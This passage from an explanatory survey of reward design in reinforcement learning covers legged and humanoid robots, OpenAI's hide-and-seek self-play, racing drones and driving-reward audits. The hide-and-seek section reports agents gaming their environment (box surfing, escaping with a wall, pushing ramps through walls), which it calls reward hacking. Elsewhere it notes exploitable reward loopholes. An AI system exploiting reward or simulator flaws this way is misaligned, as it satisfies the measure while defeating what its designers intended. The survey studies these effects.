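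Heess and colleagues also tested the humanoid on two courses that differed considerably from its training courses. The test courses included see-saws that it could not detect in advance and random forces that pushed its torso. They judged its robustness to be moderately large, based on how it moved and without a comparison group.

Other experiments measure the same effect better, although they vary the body's starting position instead of the terrain. A standard simulated walker begins each episode almost upright, with its joints in nearly the same position. Reda and colleagues trained some walkers from this narrow range of positions and others from wider ranges, keeping the reward unchanged. Averaged over ten seeds, walkers trained on the narrow range earned 2,459 points when they started within it, but only 644 when they started from a moderately wider range. Walkers trained on that wider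 range earned 2,359 from the same starts. With a still wider range, walkers trained on the narrow range earned 199, while those trained on the wider one earned 1,793.

So a policy can perform very well in the conditions it trained in and be almost useless in slightly different ones. But the effect depended on the body. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, scored 2,118 points on the widest range of starting positions after training on a narrow range, slightly more than the 2,002 it scored after training on the widest range. Reda and colleagues think some bodies soon settle into similar positions wherever they start, so training them from varied starts would add little.

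*Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) reports the same weakness in walkers trained in the standard way. They walked very well from an upright start, but fell after a small push and could not get up. The researchers then started some episodes with the walker lying on the ground, so it had to learn to get up as well as to walk. Walkers and hoppers trained from varied positions withstood pushes better, although training had included no pushes. The researchers also changed the rewards and made the bodies heavier or weaker for these new tasks, so the starting positions may not explain every improvement. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) later reported that training a real two-legged robot on varied tasks added robustness beyond what varied physics provided.

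Heess and colleagues suggest that a richer environment may make learning easier, but Reda and colleagues found that wider ranges of starting joint angles made learning slower for most bodies and lowered the final return. Both could be right if the kind of variety matters. Random starting angles give an untrained agent many unrelated problems at once, while a course that begins with low hurdles gives it an easy problem whose solution helps with the next one.

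### The missing comparison with a hand-tuned reward

Heess and colleagues did not train agents with a hand-tuned reward on the same courses. Their robustness test compared two groups with the simple reward, one on flat ground and one on varied ground. It supports the claim that varied ground helps an agent with a simple reward, but it doesn't show whether a tuned reward would have done better or worse on that ground. A full comparison would also need groups with a tuned reward on flat ground and on varied ground.

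The missing groups matter because a tuned reward can be combined with varied courses. That combination might have produced jumps that were just as reliable and looked less strange. Or the extra reward terms might have interfered, as Jeon and colleagues' upright term did when their humanoid needed to lean into turns. The DeepMind experiments don't show which would have happened.

Heess and colleagues believe that richer environments and more varied tasks are likely to improve the quality and robustness of behaviour and make it easier to learn, but they don't claim that variety will be enough. Later researchers trained real walking robots with fewer reward terms, though a real robot also has to avoid damaging its motors.

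### Consistent walkers and inconsistent humanoids

Some bodies learned much more predictable behaviour than others. The planar walker learned its skills consistently across seeds. The quadruped also varied little between seeds and handled most obstacles reliably. It jumped over gaps, sometimes with surprising accuracy, and learned to tell obstacles it could climb from those it had to walk around. It had more trouble with uneven terrain because its legs were short compared with the bumps.

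This consistency was unusual at the time. Irpan describes ten runs of a much simpler task, balancing a pendulum, in which only the random seed differed. Three runs failed, and he says that a 30% failure rate counted as working. However, Heess and colleagues give no measure of how similar the gaits were, and two walkers that both jump hurdles reliably might land quite differently.

The humanoid's behaviour varied much more, differing noticeably between seeds even with identical settings. The results also tended to depend on the algorithm, the way the agent explored, the reward, the rule for ending episodes and the network's starting weights. For each terrain, Heess and colleagues obtained several humanoids that performed well and moved in a visually pleasing way, but others had very odd gaits.

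They noticed that some humanoids with different gaits also differed in learning speed or final performance, which suggests that the worse ones had become stuck in a poor solution. Others moved differently but performed about equally well, so their gaits were probably alternative solutions to the same problem, like the robot vacuums that clean in rows or in a spiral. More training might help a humanoid that is stuck, but it gives no reason to choose between gaits with equal returns.

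HalfCheetah is rewarded for its forward speed, and in one run it got stuck moving along on its back. Irpan offers a plausible guess at why. It first learned that falling forward was better than standing still, then that a strong push turned the fall into a backflip and earned a little more. Once it was flipping consistently, learning to move along on its back was easier than learning to get up and run. The order in which a run happens to discover behaviors can therefore decide its final gait.

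The humanoid can move in many more ways than the planar walker, and its reward does little to favor one over another. For example, suppose motor commands range from −1 to 1, and six arm motors all run at half strength. The sum of their squared commands is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, which lowers the reward by 0.03 points per step. At full speed the humanoid earns nearly 4 points per step, so waving its arms reduces its reward by less than 1%. The waving therefore increases the total reward if it helps the humanoid balance even slightly, and the incentive to stop is very weak even if it doesn't.

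More obstacles would not necessarily correct the humanoid's strange arm movements. Hurdles penalise it for lifting its feet too little, and platforms can penalise it for standing too tall, but no obstacle on these courses penalised the arm movements. A narrow corridor might have.

DeepMind's researchers recognised this problem from the beginning, admitting in their 2017 announcement that movements learned from scratch often do not look human. In *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation*, released alongside the obstacle courses, Merel, Tassa and colleagues (2017) observe that simple rewards tend to produce movement that is too stereotyped and unlike a person's. They instead trained policies to imitate recordings of people. In adversarial imitation, a second network learns to distinguish the policy's movements from the recorded ones, and the policy earns reward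 when that network classifies its movements as a person's. The recordings didn't need to include muscle forces or come from a body with the same proportions as the simulated one. A higher-level controller could then combine the learned skills to do new tasks.

About five years later, Google DeepMind's *From motor control to embodied intelligence* identified two problems with the humanoid on the obstacle courses. The humanoid had needed a large amount of experience before it could even get off the ground, and its movements were too peculiar to be practical for robots. The solution again began with recordings of people and animals. One network learned to turn a short description of an intended movement into motor commands that reproduced it. To learn a new task, a second network only had to choose the intended movements.

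This also made exploration easier. An untrained agent that sends random commands to its joints twitches and falls over, but one that chooses randomly among intended movements still produces something like walking or turning. After training on a small amount of motion capture, a simulated humanoid learned to carry a box from one place to another with only a sparse reward. The task reward could stay simple because the recordings already supplied most of the information about how to move.

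## Walking robots trained with fewer reward terms

Rewards for real robots usually include many penalties that protect the hardware. But several teams have trained real walking robots using rewards with few terms, partly by using other parts of the training setup to specify what the omitted terms would have.

### One reward for nine bodies

Hafner, Hertweck and colleagues (2020), in *Towards General and Autonomous Learning of Core Skills*, used the same rewards for nine robot bodies with two, three, four or six legs. They worked mostly in simulation, but they also trained one of the nine, a four-legged robot, as a physical machine. The reward for walking was:

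reward = k(v + 0.5f) + 0.1u

Here v is the speed of the body in the desired direction and f is the average speed of the feet in that direction. The value of u falls from 1 when the robot is upright to 0.05 when it leans by 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees). When the robot moves in the desired direction, k falls from 1 to 0.05 as its turning rate rises to 0.5 radians per second, so the robot earns little for walking in a curve. A robot that walks straight and upright at 0.6 metres per second averages 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1 point per step, while one that stands still earns 0.1.

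The foot term has little effect on which gait is best. Over a full stride, each foot travels as far as the body does, so f averages to v however the robot moves its legs. The term mainly helps early in training, when the robot can get some reward for swinging a leg forward before it has learned to move its body. Hafner and colleagues found that it made learning faster and more robust.

The reward has no penalty for effort or for shaking the joints. Instead, the team limited how far each joint could turn and averaged the last five commands before sending them to the motor. If the policy flipped a joint's command between two extremes at every step, the averaging would shrink the flips to a fifth of their size. A reward with many terms would discourage such shaking with an action-rate penalty.

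In simulation, the four- and six-legged robots learned to walk forwards in 160 to 310 episodes of 20 seconds, and reached 0.59 to 0.70 metres per second. The two-legged robots needed 1,100 to 1,200 episodes and reached 1.20 to 1.45 metres per second. One two-legged robot had arms and learned to swing them as it walked. The three-legged robot reached only 0.01 metres per second, so the shared reward did not produce useful walking in every robot.

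The researchers also replaced the feet of two bipedal robots with passive wheels, like inline skates, and the robots learned to skate with the same reward formula. The formula didn't need a description of skating, but the researchers had to measure how the wheels turned, because the reward estimates the body's speed by assuming that the lowest point of the feet is stationary on the ground. This assumption leaves room for reward hacking, since a robot that slid its lowest foot backwards while staying in place would seem to be moving forwards. In practice, the robots learned useful gaits even on ground where the assumption sometimes failed.

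The physical four-legged robot learned to walk in about 130 episodes, or 40 minutes of movement. It reached about 0.3 metres per second, roughly half its speed in simulation. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how repeatable the result is.

None of the robots could see the ground, and how well they handled uneven ground depended heavily on their bodies. In simulation, the six-legged robot coped with height differences of up to 20 centimetres, the four-legged one with 4 centimetres and the two-legged ones with about 1 centimetre.

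### Energy use and gaits at three speeds

A penalty on energy can lead a robot to different gaits at different speeds, as Fu, Kumar and colleagues showed in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots* (2021). They trained the A1, a small four-legged robot, with this reward:

reward = 20v* − 20|v − v*| − s² − t² − 0.04P

In this formula, v is the forward speed, v* is the target speed, s is the sideways speed, t is the turning rate and P is the mechanical power of the 12 motors. The first term is a bonus for staying upright. It is just large enough to cancel the speed penalty for standing still, so a motionless robot earns 0. A robot that walks straight at a target speed of 0.375 metres per second earns 7.5 points per step, minus a penalty for the energy it uses.

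No reward term specifies the order in which the feet should land. Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three target speeds, and each policy learned a different gait. The table compares the energy each policy used in simulation with the energy used by a conventional controller, which plans its movements with a physics model.

| Target speed (m/s) | Learned gait | Energy per metre, learned policy | Energy per metre, conventional controller | Speed of the real robot (m/s) |
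|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | Walking, one foot at a time | 30.7 | 87.0 | 0.396 |
| 0.9 | Trotting, with diagonal pairs of feet | 41.2 | 77.2 | 0.914 |
| 1.5 | Bouncing, with all feet off the ground for about half of each cycle | 90.7 | 93.9 | 1.714 |

If the energy figures are in joules, the learned walk earns about 7.0 points per step at 0.375 metres per second. A walk that used as much energy as the conventional controller's would earn about 6.2. The energy term is therefore large enough to affect the choice of gait, but too small to make standing still worthwhile. The learned policies unsurprisingly used less energy than the conventional controller, which did not directly minimise it.

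The energy term and uneven training ground were both necessary. When Fu and colleagues removed the energy term, every policy learned to tap its feet rapidly, which could burn out a real robot's motors. They trained the main policies on slightly uneven ground instead of adding reward terms for lifting the feet. With the same reward on perfectly flat ground, all the training runs ended in unnatural, unstable gaits.

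For rough terrain, the team trained a policy on sharper bumps and varied friction and the robot's load over much wider ranges. On rocks and loose planks, the real robot took irregular steps that depended on the ground beneath it. The gaits on ordinary ground also tolerated some change. The robot kept the same trotting pattern with 1 kilogram of water strapped to its back, twice the heaviest load in its training.

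As with Sun and colleagues' longer reward, predicting which gait the robot will learn would require knowing how much energy each gait uses, and even that might not be enough. A single policy trained for all speeds learned only walking and trotting, and it trotted at high speeds even though bouncing would have used less energy. To get all three gaits in one policy, the researchers first had it imitate the three separate policies, then phased out the imitation.

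### A humanoid that learns to walk in 15 minutes

A humanoid is harder to keep upright than a four-legged robot, and its reward often has 20 or more terms. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, used fewer than ten to train two humanoids, the Unitree G1 and the Booster T1. Training took 15 minutes on a single RTX 4090 graphics card, with random physics, rough terrain and regular pushes. The reward covered:

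- following the commanded speed and turning rate
- raising each foot to a target height as it swings
- staying close to a default pose
- keeping the feet parallel and not crossing them
- staying up, with a bonus at every step
- keeping the torso upright
- changing the motor commands smoothly.

This reward is short but only partly generic, because its terms for foot height, default pose and foot placement describe how the robot should walk. However, the team used almost the same reward for both robots and for three learning algorithms, so it needed little adjustment between settings. This is encouraging because Booth and colleagues found that rewards often fail to carry over to other algorithms, although their grid world was a very different setting.

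Seo and colleagues achieved the 15-minute training time with FastSAC and FastTD3, two algorithms that reuse old experience instead of discarding it after each update. PPO learned much more slowly with the same reward. The researchers did not compare their short reward with a long one, so the experiment shows only that a short reward can be enough, not that it speeds up learning. They argue that fewer terms make tuning quicker, which is plausible, but they did not measure this. They also put the policies on real robots, but their walking results are learning curves from simulation, and they report no measurements of how well the real robots walked.

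### Instructions outside the reward

Much of what a longer reward would specify appears elsewhere in Seo and colleagues' training setup:

| Part of the setup | Effect on the learned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ending the episode when anything except a foot touches the ground | Discourages falling and crawling |
| Mirror-image copies of the robot's experience | Encourage a symmetrical gait without a limp |
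| A commanded speed of zero 20% of the time | Teaches the robot to stand still instead of marching on the spot |
| Penalties that grow as the robot stays up for longer | Let a beginner experiment before it has to move neatly |
| Random friction, mass, motor response and delays | Discourage gaits that work only with one set of physics |
| Pushes every 5 to 10 seconds, or every 1 to 3 seconds in the hardest version | Discourage gaits with little margin for balance |

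The team used a discount factor of 0.97 for walking. If a robot would otherwise have earned 1 point per step forever, ending the episode reduces its discounted return by 1/(1 − 0.97), or about 33 points.

Increasing the penalties over the course of training makes the robot less likely to just stand still early on, as Fu and colleagues' robot did for a while.

All of these settings need tuning too, including how hard to push the robot and how quickly to raise the penalties. But a range of friction or a time between pushes has a physical meaning, like the spacing of the points in Dugar and colleagues' reward.

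### Motion tracking with a handful of terms

A reference motion can replace even more of the reward. In motion tracking, a program adapts a recorded movement, usually a person's, to the robot's body, and the robot learns to reproduce it. *BeyondMimic* (Liao, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used this method to teach a real humanoid to sprint, turn cartwheels and spin in the air.

At each step, the robot can earn up to 1 point each for matching the positions, orientations, speeds and rotation rates of selected body parts. Three penalties discourage joint positions near their limits, jerky commands and collisions between parts of the body. None of these terms is specific to cartwheels, and the team used the same settings for every motion.

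Other parts of the training also keep the robot close to the reference. An episode ends if the torso's height or tilt, or the height of a hand or foot, deviates too far from the recording. New episodes start more often in parts of the motion where the robot has recently failed, so it practices the hard parts more.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *OmniRetarget*, extended this approach to movements that involve objects. They list five reward terms for all their tasks, counting the four tracking measures as one term and adding another for tracking the object. They copied the weights from Liao and colleagues without tuning them. In a 30-second sequence controlled by one policy, a real G1 carried a 4.6-kilogram chair to a platform, climbed up using the chair as a step, jumped off and rolled.

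The quality of the reference motions strongly affected the results. Yang and colleagues converted the same human recordings with four different programs, then trained policies with identical rewards and settings. On tasks with objects, the success rate in simulation was 82.2% with their program and 71.3%, 50.8% and 3.9% with the others. The weaker programs produced motions in which the robot's feet slid along the floor or its hands passed through a box. Yang and colleagues' program uses hard constraints to remove sliding feet and impossible joint angles before training starts. Earlier projects often added reward terms for slipping and foot contact to make up for such faults.

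Even with such a short reward, Yang and colleagues had to make manual changes for one difficult movement, a backflip off a wall. A person bends the foot to keep a grip, but the G1's foot is rigid, so the robot could not exactly copy even a good recording of a person. The team dropped the term for foot orientation and doubled the permitted position error for the hands and feet, from 0.25 to 0.5 metres. The robot then succeeded in all five real attempts.

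Motion tracking makes a robot's behaviour much more predictable, since anyone can watch the reference motion beforehand, but the robot can do little beyond what the references cover. Yang and colleagues' policies don't sense the box or the platform, and they performed poorly when the team varied the objects in training but kept a single reference motion. The team therefore generated a new reference for each variation from one human demonstration, and policies trained on the full set succeeded 79.1% of the time.

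Other teams still use more terms for motion tracking. *ECHO* (2026) describes a humanoid that follows movements generated from written instructions. Its reward table has 15 rows, including two for the time the feet spend in the air.

### Removing one part at a time

In *LoComposition*, Kordos, Franz and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of such a system matter by removing each one and training again. They used the Go2, a four-legged robot that had to cross stairs, slopes and platforms. Their reward has only three terms, two for following the commanded speed and turning rate and one that penalizes mechanical power. It has no terms for foot height, air time or posture.

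The algorithm handles hardware limits, such as a maximum torque of 20 newton metres at each joint, separately from the reward terms. When the robot exceeds a limit, the algorithm calculates a number δ between 0 and 0.25 based on the size of the violation. It then multiplies the reward for that step and the value of all later rewards by 1 − δ, as if the episode had ended with probability δ. For example, a robot that earns 1 point per step with a discount factor of 0.99 has a return of 100 if it obeys the limits. If it breaks one badly enough that δ is 0.25 at every step, its return falls to 0.75/(1 − 0.99 × 0.75), or about 2.9. The designers can therefore state a limit directly, without first deciding how to weigh torque against speed in the reward.

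The table shows simulation results averaged over 12 seeds, or three for the version with limits as penalties. The terrain level is the difficulty of the ground the robot learned to cross. The energy cost is the energy used per metre on flat ground, divided by the robot's weight. The last column shows how often the worst joint or other measurement was over its limit.

| Version | Terrain level | Energy cost | Time over a limit |
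|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 3.11 | 0.28 | 0.5% |
| No energy penalty | 3.72 | 1.18 | 0.9% |
| No hardware limits | 2.5 | 1.53 | 53.4% |
| Limits as reward penalties | 3.01 | 0.34 | 1.9% |
| No map of the ground ahead | 1.4 | Not measured | 1.4% |
| Added rules for air time and foot contact | 2.65 | 0.43 | 0.9% |
| Conventional long reward | 3.0 | 0.64 | 13.3% |

The short reward did about as well on rough ground as the conventional one and used less than half the energy. The conventional reward did not include the same energy penalty, which gave the short reward an advantage in the energy comparison. A more carefully tuned set of conventional terms might also have done better. But adding rules for air time and foot contact made the robot worse at crossing terrain, which the new method did not train on directly. The robot kept a bounding gait with those rules but learned a more efficient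 trot without them.

The version without an energy penalty did best on rough ground in simulation but much worse on a real robot. On a sequence of two platforms and a ramp, it failed all five attempts, while the full method succeeded in four of five. It probably failed because its bounding gait left all four feet off the ground 22% to 26% of the time, which makes small timing errors more serious. The team did not test the conventional reward on the real robot, so these trials don't compare a short reward with a long one.

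The full method was consistent across seeds. The 95% confidence interval for its energy use was only ±0.01, which implies that single runs typically differed from the average by about 0.02. The robot trotted at every speed, although Fu and colleagues' similar reward had produced three gaits. Kordos and colleagues suggest this may be because their penalty applies to energy per second, not per metre. Another possible cause is that they trained one policy for all speeds. Fu and colleagues lost one of their gaits when they did the same.

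Other tests found that gait terms helped a great deal. In *H^2MARL* (2026), removing the term against slipping feet from a humanoid's reward doubled the robot's speed error and made its energy cost about seven times as high. Removing a term for alternating the left and right feet raised the energy cost about sixfold. These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Kordos and colleagues. Removing a term from a finished reward shows how much that reward depends on it, but a different reward, with an energy penalty and firm limits, may not need it.

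Some reward terms matter only because the designers want a particular style of movement. *SKATER* (2026) describes a humanoid on roller skates that had to move by swizzling, in which both skates stay on the ground and glide apart and together. Without the term for symmetry, the robot shuffled but survived more often under ordinary commands than with the full reward. Without the term against wheels slipping sideways, it lifted its feet as if stepping. Hafner and colleagues' robots learned to skate without any such terms, but their designers accepted any kind of skating. In *Physics-Guided Biomechanical Gait Adaptation for Humanoid Locomotion on Extreme Sloped Terrains* (2026), a humanoid crossed 20-degree slopes every time after only the first stage of training, though slowly and in a crouch. A second stage, with terms for posture and gait, made it faster and more upright.

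What a robot can sense may matter more than any reward term. *A Change of Frame Makes the Capture Point Proprioceptive* (2026) reports tests on a humanoid that balances on one leg. Removing the most useful reward term lowered success from 98.9% to 73.3%, but hiding the motion of the robot's centre of mass lowered it to 55.6%. Kordos and colleagues' robot also did much worse without its map of the ground.

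Long rewards can also contain terms that nobody has shown to be useful. In *Fingers as Legs* (2026), researchers trained a robot hand to walk on its fingers and tested the reward over 12 seeds. The benefit of one term, for direction, remained uncertain after six further comparisons. The researchers kept the term because they had already used it to train the policies for the real hand.

A single reward term can also affect whether training works. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a four-legged robot, with wheels on its feet, that learned to lift its feet as it moved. The researchers then removed the reward's penalty on jerky sequences of commands and trained with three seeds. In one run the robot learned to roll on its wheels, and the other two runs collapsed. Three runs are too few to estimate how often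 each outcome would occur, but they show that the effect of removing a term can depend on the seed.

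## Hide-and-seek with a win-or-lose reward

The designers of walking robots had to choose the slopes, pushes and loads used in training. In a competitive game, much of the difficulty comes from opponents, who change as they learn. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated teams to play hide-and-seek with a reward based almost entirely on who could see whom. The agents learned to build shelters, use ramps to climb over walls and put the ramps out of reach, although no part of the reward was based on boxes or ramps.

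### The rules and the reward

Each game has one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a physics simulator called MuJoCo. An agent can move, grab a nearby object and lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 time steps. During the first 96, the seekers can't move and nobody earns any reward, so the hiders have time to prepare. After that, the reward at each step is:

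- +1 for every hider if all the hiders are hidden, and −1 for every hider if a seeker can see any of them
- the opposite for every seeker
- −10 for an agent that goes outside an 18-metre square.

A hider that stays out of sight by leaving the square gets 1 − 10 = −9 points for that step, which is worse than the −1 for being seen. The penalty keeps agents inside the square but doesn't otherwise restrict how they play. The reward is therefore simple and generic, and it is the same in every layout. It is also dense, because agents receive it at every step of the seeking phase.

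A program varies the rooms and walls, the number of boxes, the team sizes and the starting positions from game to game. Agents receive the positions and velocities of whatever is in view, along with distance readings from sensors around their bodies, rather than images.

### Why an improving opponent works as a curriculum

Baker and colleagues used self-play, training each agent among copies of itself so that the other agents improved as it did. The agents shared one neural network and learned with PPO, but each acted on its own observations.

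A beginning hider learns little from expert seekers. If they find it within seconds whatever it does, every action gets about the same reward, so the algorithm can't tell which actions to reinforce. The hider also learns little from a seeker that hardly moves, because almost any hiding place works. When the two sides are about equally skilled, a slightly better hiding place can change the result, so the reward contains more information about which actions help. DeepMind's track of gradually rising hurdles also kept the difficulty close to the agent's ability, but a designer chose the heights.

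Opponents also change which behaviour is worth learning. While the seekers are clumsy, a hider can run away and gains little from building a shelter. Once the seekers chase well, running away fails and a shelter becomes valuable. A sequence of tasks that agents create for one another in this way is called an autocurriculum.

### Six stages of play

Baker and colleagues identified six stages:

| New behaviour | Approximate number of games played |
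|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and walls, and lock the boxes | 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | 100 million |
| Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them | 110 million |
| Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the shelter ("box surfing") | 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

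Suppose the hiders build a shelter that no seeker can enter. Each hider earns 1 point in each of the 144 steps of the seeking phase, for a return of 144 before discounting. If a seeker uses a ramp to climb in after 44 steps and keeps a hider in view for the remaining 100, each hider's return falls to 44 − 100 = −56. If the hiders lock the ramps away beforehand, their return is 144 again. They have almost no incentive to do this until the seekers can use ramps, when the incentive becomes strong.

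In this example, the hiders have the same return before the seekers learn to use ramps and after the hiders learn to lock the ramps away, even though both teams improved in between. OpenAI, where Baker and colleagues did the work, warns that reward alone is a poor measure of progress in such games. The researchers tracked the stages with other statistics, such as how far the agents moved boxes and ramps.

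The later stages required a lot of experience. In a comparison of training scale, the default settings took about 132 million games and 34 hours to reach ramp defence. Runs that used much less experience per update never reached it in the number of games allowed. An observer who stopped one of those runs would have seen shelters and perhaps ramp use, and could easily have concluded that no new strategies would emerge.

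### Exploits of the simulator

Box surfing works because the simulator lets an agent move by applying a force to itself, even when it is not touching the ground. A seeker brings a box to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp, steps onto the box and grabs it. When the seeker then pushes itself forward, the box moves with it.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of unexpected results in machine learning, describes two more exploits. In early versions the play area had no boundary, and the hiders learned to grab a movable wall and run backwards indefinitely, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The researchers added boundary walls and the penalty for leaving the area. Hiders also discovered that pushing a ramp into a corner at the right angle forced it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach.

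All three count as reward hacking, but the team reward correctly reflected which team was winning. So Dharna and colleagues classify these cases as weaknesses in the environment, unlike the bicycle's progress bonus, which was a poor measure of success. A more detailed reward for good hiding would not have fixed the physics. The designers could have added a penalty for each exploit, but only after discovering it.

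The competition made such flaws more likely to matter. Once the hiders locked the ramps away, the seekers lost their best way into a shelter, so any other way in would earn them a lot of reward. Self-play therefore searches a simulator quite thoroughly for errors, which is useful for finding them but not for training a policy to use on a real machine.

### Games with less variety

The agents needed variety from the environment as well as from their opponents. When Baker and colleagues made the environment less random, fewer of the six stages appeared. In some of these games, the hiders settled on a cruder strategy of running around with boxes as movable shields. A simpler version of the game, with a room in one corner, produced four stages. During these, hiders blocked the doorways with boxes, seekers used a ramp to climb in, and hiders then learned to keep the ramp away from them.

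This tests environment diversity more directly than DeepMind's work does, because the researchers changed how varied the environment was and looked at which behaviours disappeared. The hiders may have had the same problem as a robot vacuum trained in only one flat. If the same corner is always a good hiding place, they can learn a fixed route to it without learning to build.

Some of the design work went into the game. Baker and colleagues found that seemingly small choices, such as the minimum number of long boxes and whether locks belonged to a team or to a single agent, could greatly increase the training required. Long boxes make good walls, so having enough of them makes it easier for agents to stumble on a shelter. The designers did not reward shelter-building, but they gave the agents suitable materials, a way to lock them in place and time to build.

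### Comparison with a reward for novelty

Agents without opponents can also learn to use objects if they earn rewards for exploring, an approach called intrinsic motivation. Baker and colleagues tested a version that counts an agent's visits to each state and rewards the agent for reaching states it has rarely visited.

The result depended on how the researchers defined a state. When a state contained only the boxes' positions on the floor, the agent moved around and pushed the boxes a lot, since moving a box was the only way to reach a new state. When they added the boxes' rotation and speed, or used everything the hide-and-seek agents could observe, the agents moved the boxes much less. With so many measurements, almost any action leads to a new state. Random network distillation, a method designed for such complicated observations, did only slightly better.

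OpenAI describes the novelty-seeking agents' movements as seemingly undirected, whereas the hide-and-seek agents did things people could easily interpret, such as building shelters. That judgement somewhat favours hide-and-seek, because people already know what good play looks like in that game and have no similar standard for novelty. The measurements of box movement are stronger evidence. They suggest that a designer has to choose which features count towards a novelty reward, much as someone has to choose the terms of a hand-tuned reward.

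### Limited transfer to new tasks

To test whether hide-and-seek had taught the agents general skills that would help them learn related tasks faster, Baker and colleagues trained them further on five new tasks, including counting objects, locking boxes in a set order and building a shelter around a cylinder. They compared these agents with untrained networks and with agents pretrained on the novelty reward.

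The hide-and-seek agents did modestly better than both the novelty-trained agents and the untrained networks on three tasks. On counting, they did slightly worse than the novelty-trained agents. They also learned to build the shelter a little more slowly than the untrained networks, even though they had built shelters in millions of games. OpenAI suggests that the agents' skills were so entangled with the game that a small amount of further training could not separate a skill such as moving a box precisely from the goal of hiding from the seekers.

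Random layouts had made the agents good at hide-and-seek in many rooms, but their goal was the same in every room. They therefore had no incentive to learn a building skill that would also work for another purpose.

### What an observer could have foreseen

Someone who knew only the reward could predict that hiders would stay out of sight and seekers would look for them, but not that hiders would build shelters or that seekers would use ramps. They could guess both from a list of the objects and actions, since boxes that lock are obvious building material and a ramp is an obvious way over a wall. Someone who knew the whole game could probably have foreseen the first four stages, though not that the seekers would need about 75 million more games to learn to use ramps after the first shelters appeared.

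Baker and colleagues expected ramp defence to be the last stage, and were surprised by the two that followed. To foresee box surfing, they would have had to realise that an agent can push itself while off the ground, and that this lets it ride a box. Both facts followed from rules they had written. Agents found further tactics in variants of the game with food, and in one variant the hiders trapped the seekers in a corner. Trapping the seekers makes sense when hiders are rewarded for not being seen, but few people would list it in advance.

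There is less evidence on repeatability. Baker and colleagues plot three seeds but do not state how many runs reached all six stages, and OpenAI describes "as many as six" strategies. They did get all six when each agent had its own network, although this took more experience. The order of the stages is probably more dependable than their timing, because each strategy is a response to the one before. Seekers have no reason to surf on boxes until the hiders have taken the ramps. The design choices that slowed learning so much suggest that nobody could have predicted how long a modified game would take to reach a given stage.

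### Racing drones and a pretrained player

In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025) tested self-play on small racing drones. They also compared it with a denser, more prescriptive reward, which neither DeepMind's study nor the hide-and-seek work did. They trained four kinds of policy, with or without an opponent and with either a sparse or a dense reward. The dense reward increased with progress towards the next gate. The sparse reward gave 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it while behind and 50 for completing a lap first, with small penalties for crashing and for turning sharply. This sparse reward is not purely win-or-lose, since a drone in last place still earns points at each gate.

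The dense reward worked better for a drone that trained alone on a track without obstacles. On one track, laps took 4.76 seconds with the dense reward and 5.29 with the sparse reward. When the researchers added obstacles that forced the drone to fly away from a gate before reaching it, the drone trained with the dense reward completed no successful runs on either track. With the sparse reward, it succeeded in 98% of runs on the easier track and in none on the harder one.

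The dense reward barely penalises the detour. Suppose a gate is 4 metres away and the drone has to back off to 5 metres to get round an obstacle. It loses 1 point and then earns 5 on the way in, for a total of 4, the same as for flying straight there. Only discounting makes the detour slightly worse. But the drone loses reward immediately and regains it only if it finds the way round, so training can easily settle on hovering or crashing near the obstacle. Pasumarti and colleagues also think the dense reward restricted exploration.

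Training with the sparse reward and an opponent gave the best results. In simulated races against the other three kinds of policy, drones trained this way won about 91% of the time on average, and they handled the obstacles. They also learned to block a rival, and they flew more cautiously after it crashed, averaging 5.3 metres per second instead of 5.9. Adding an opponent and an overtaking bonus to training with the dense reward did not help, so competition alone can't explain the improvement. On real drones, the gap between simulated and actual speed was 0.43 metres per second for the competitive policy and 0.76 for the dense-reward policy trained alone.

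All three seeds produced competitive policies, though their returns varied more during training than those of drones that trained alone. The drones raced on the same tracks they had trained on, and the policy had no direct information about where the obstacles were, so the results don't show that it could handle a new track. In three real races against a policy trained with both the dense reward and an opponent, the best policy crashed every time, twice while clearly ahead. The other drone flew badly in ways the policy had not met in self-play, because an opponent that learns alongside an agent provides a lot of variety, but mostly the kind that good opponents produce.

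*AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from the company MirroS, returned to hide-and-seek with a pretrained AI model in place of an untrained network. One hider and one seeker saw the game through generated images, acted by writing short programs and kept notes on what had worked. The hider was building shelters within about 20 games, and the seeker was using a ramp within about 50. MirroS cautions against a direct comparison of efficiency with OpenAI's experiment, since the model had already learned about walls and ramps. The model's training data may also have included descriptions of that experiment, and the report describes only one recorded run. The result shows that prior knowledge can replace most of the trial and error needed to find these strategies, but it is weak evidence that the reward and the game would lead any learner to them.

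## Learning to drive by self-play

Hide-and-seek is zero-sum, whereas drivers on a road have separate destinations and all do better if nobody crashes. Self-play can still produce skilled drivers, but a policy that drives well among copies of itself may not do so among people. Earlier researchers mostly relied on hand-tuned driving rewards, and an audit of those rewards found serious errors.

### An audit of hand-designed driving rewards

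In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues examined 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and developed eight checks for finding flaws in a reward. One check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, so it should earn the higher return. Knox and colleagues could estimate both returns for nine of the rewards, and seven of them gave the crashing car the higher return.

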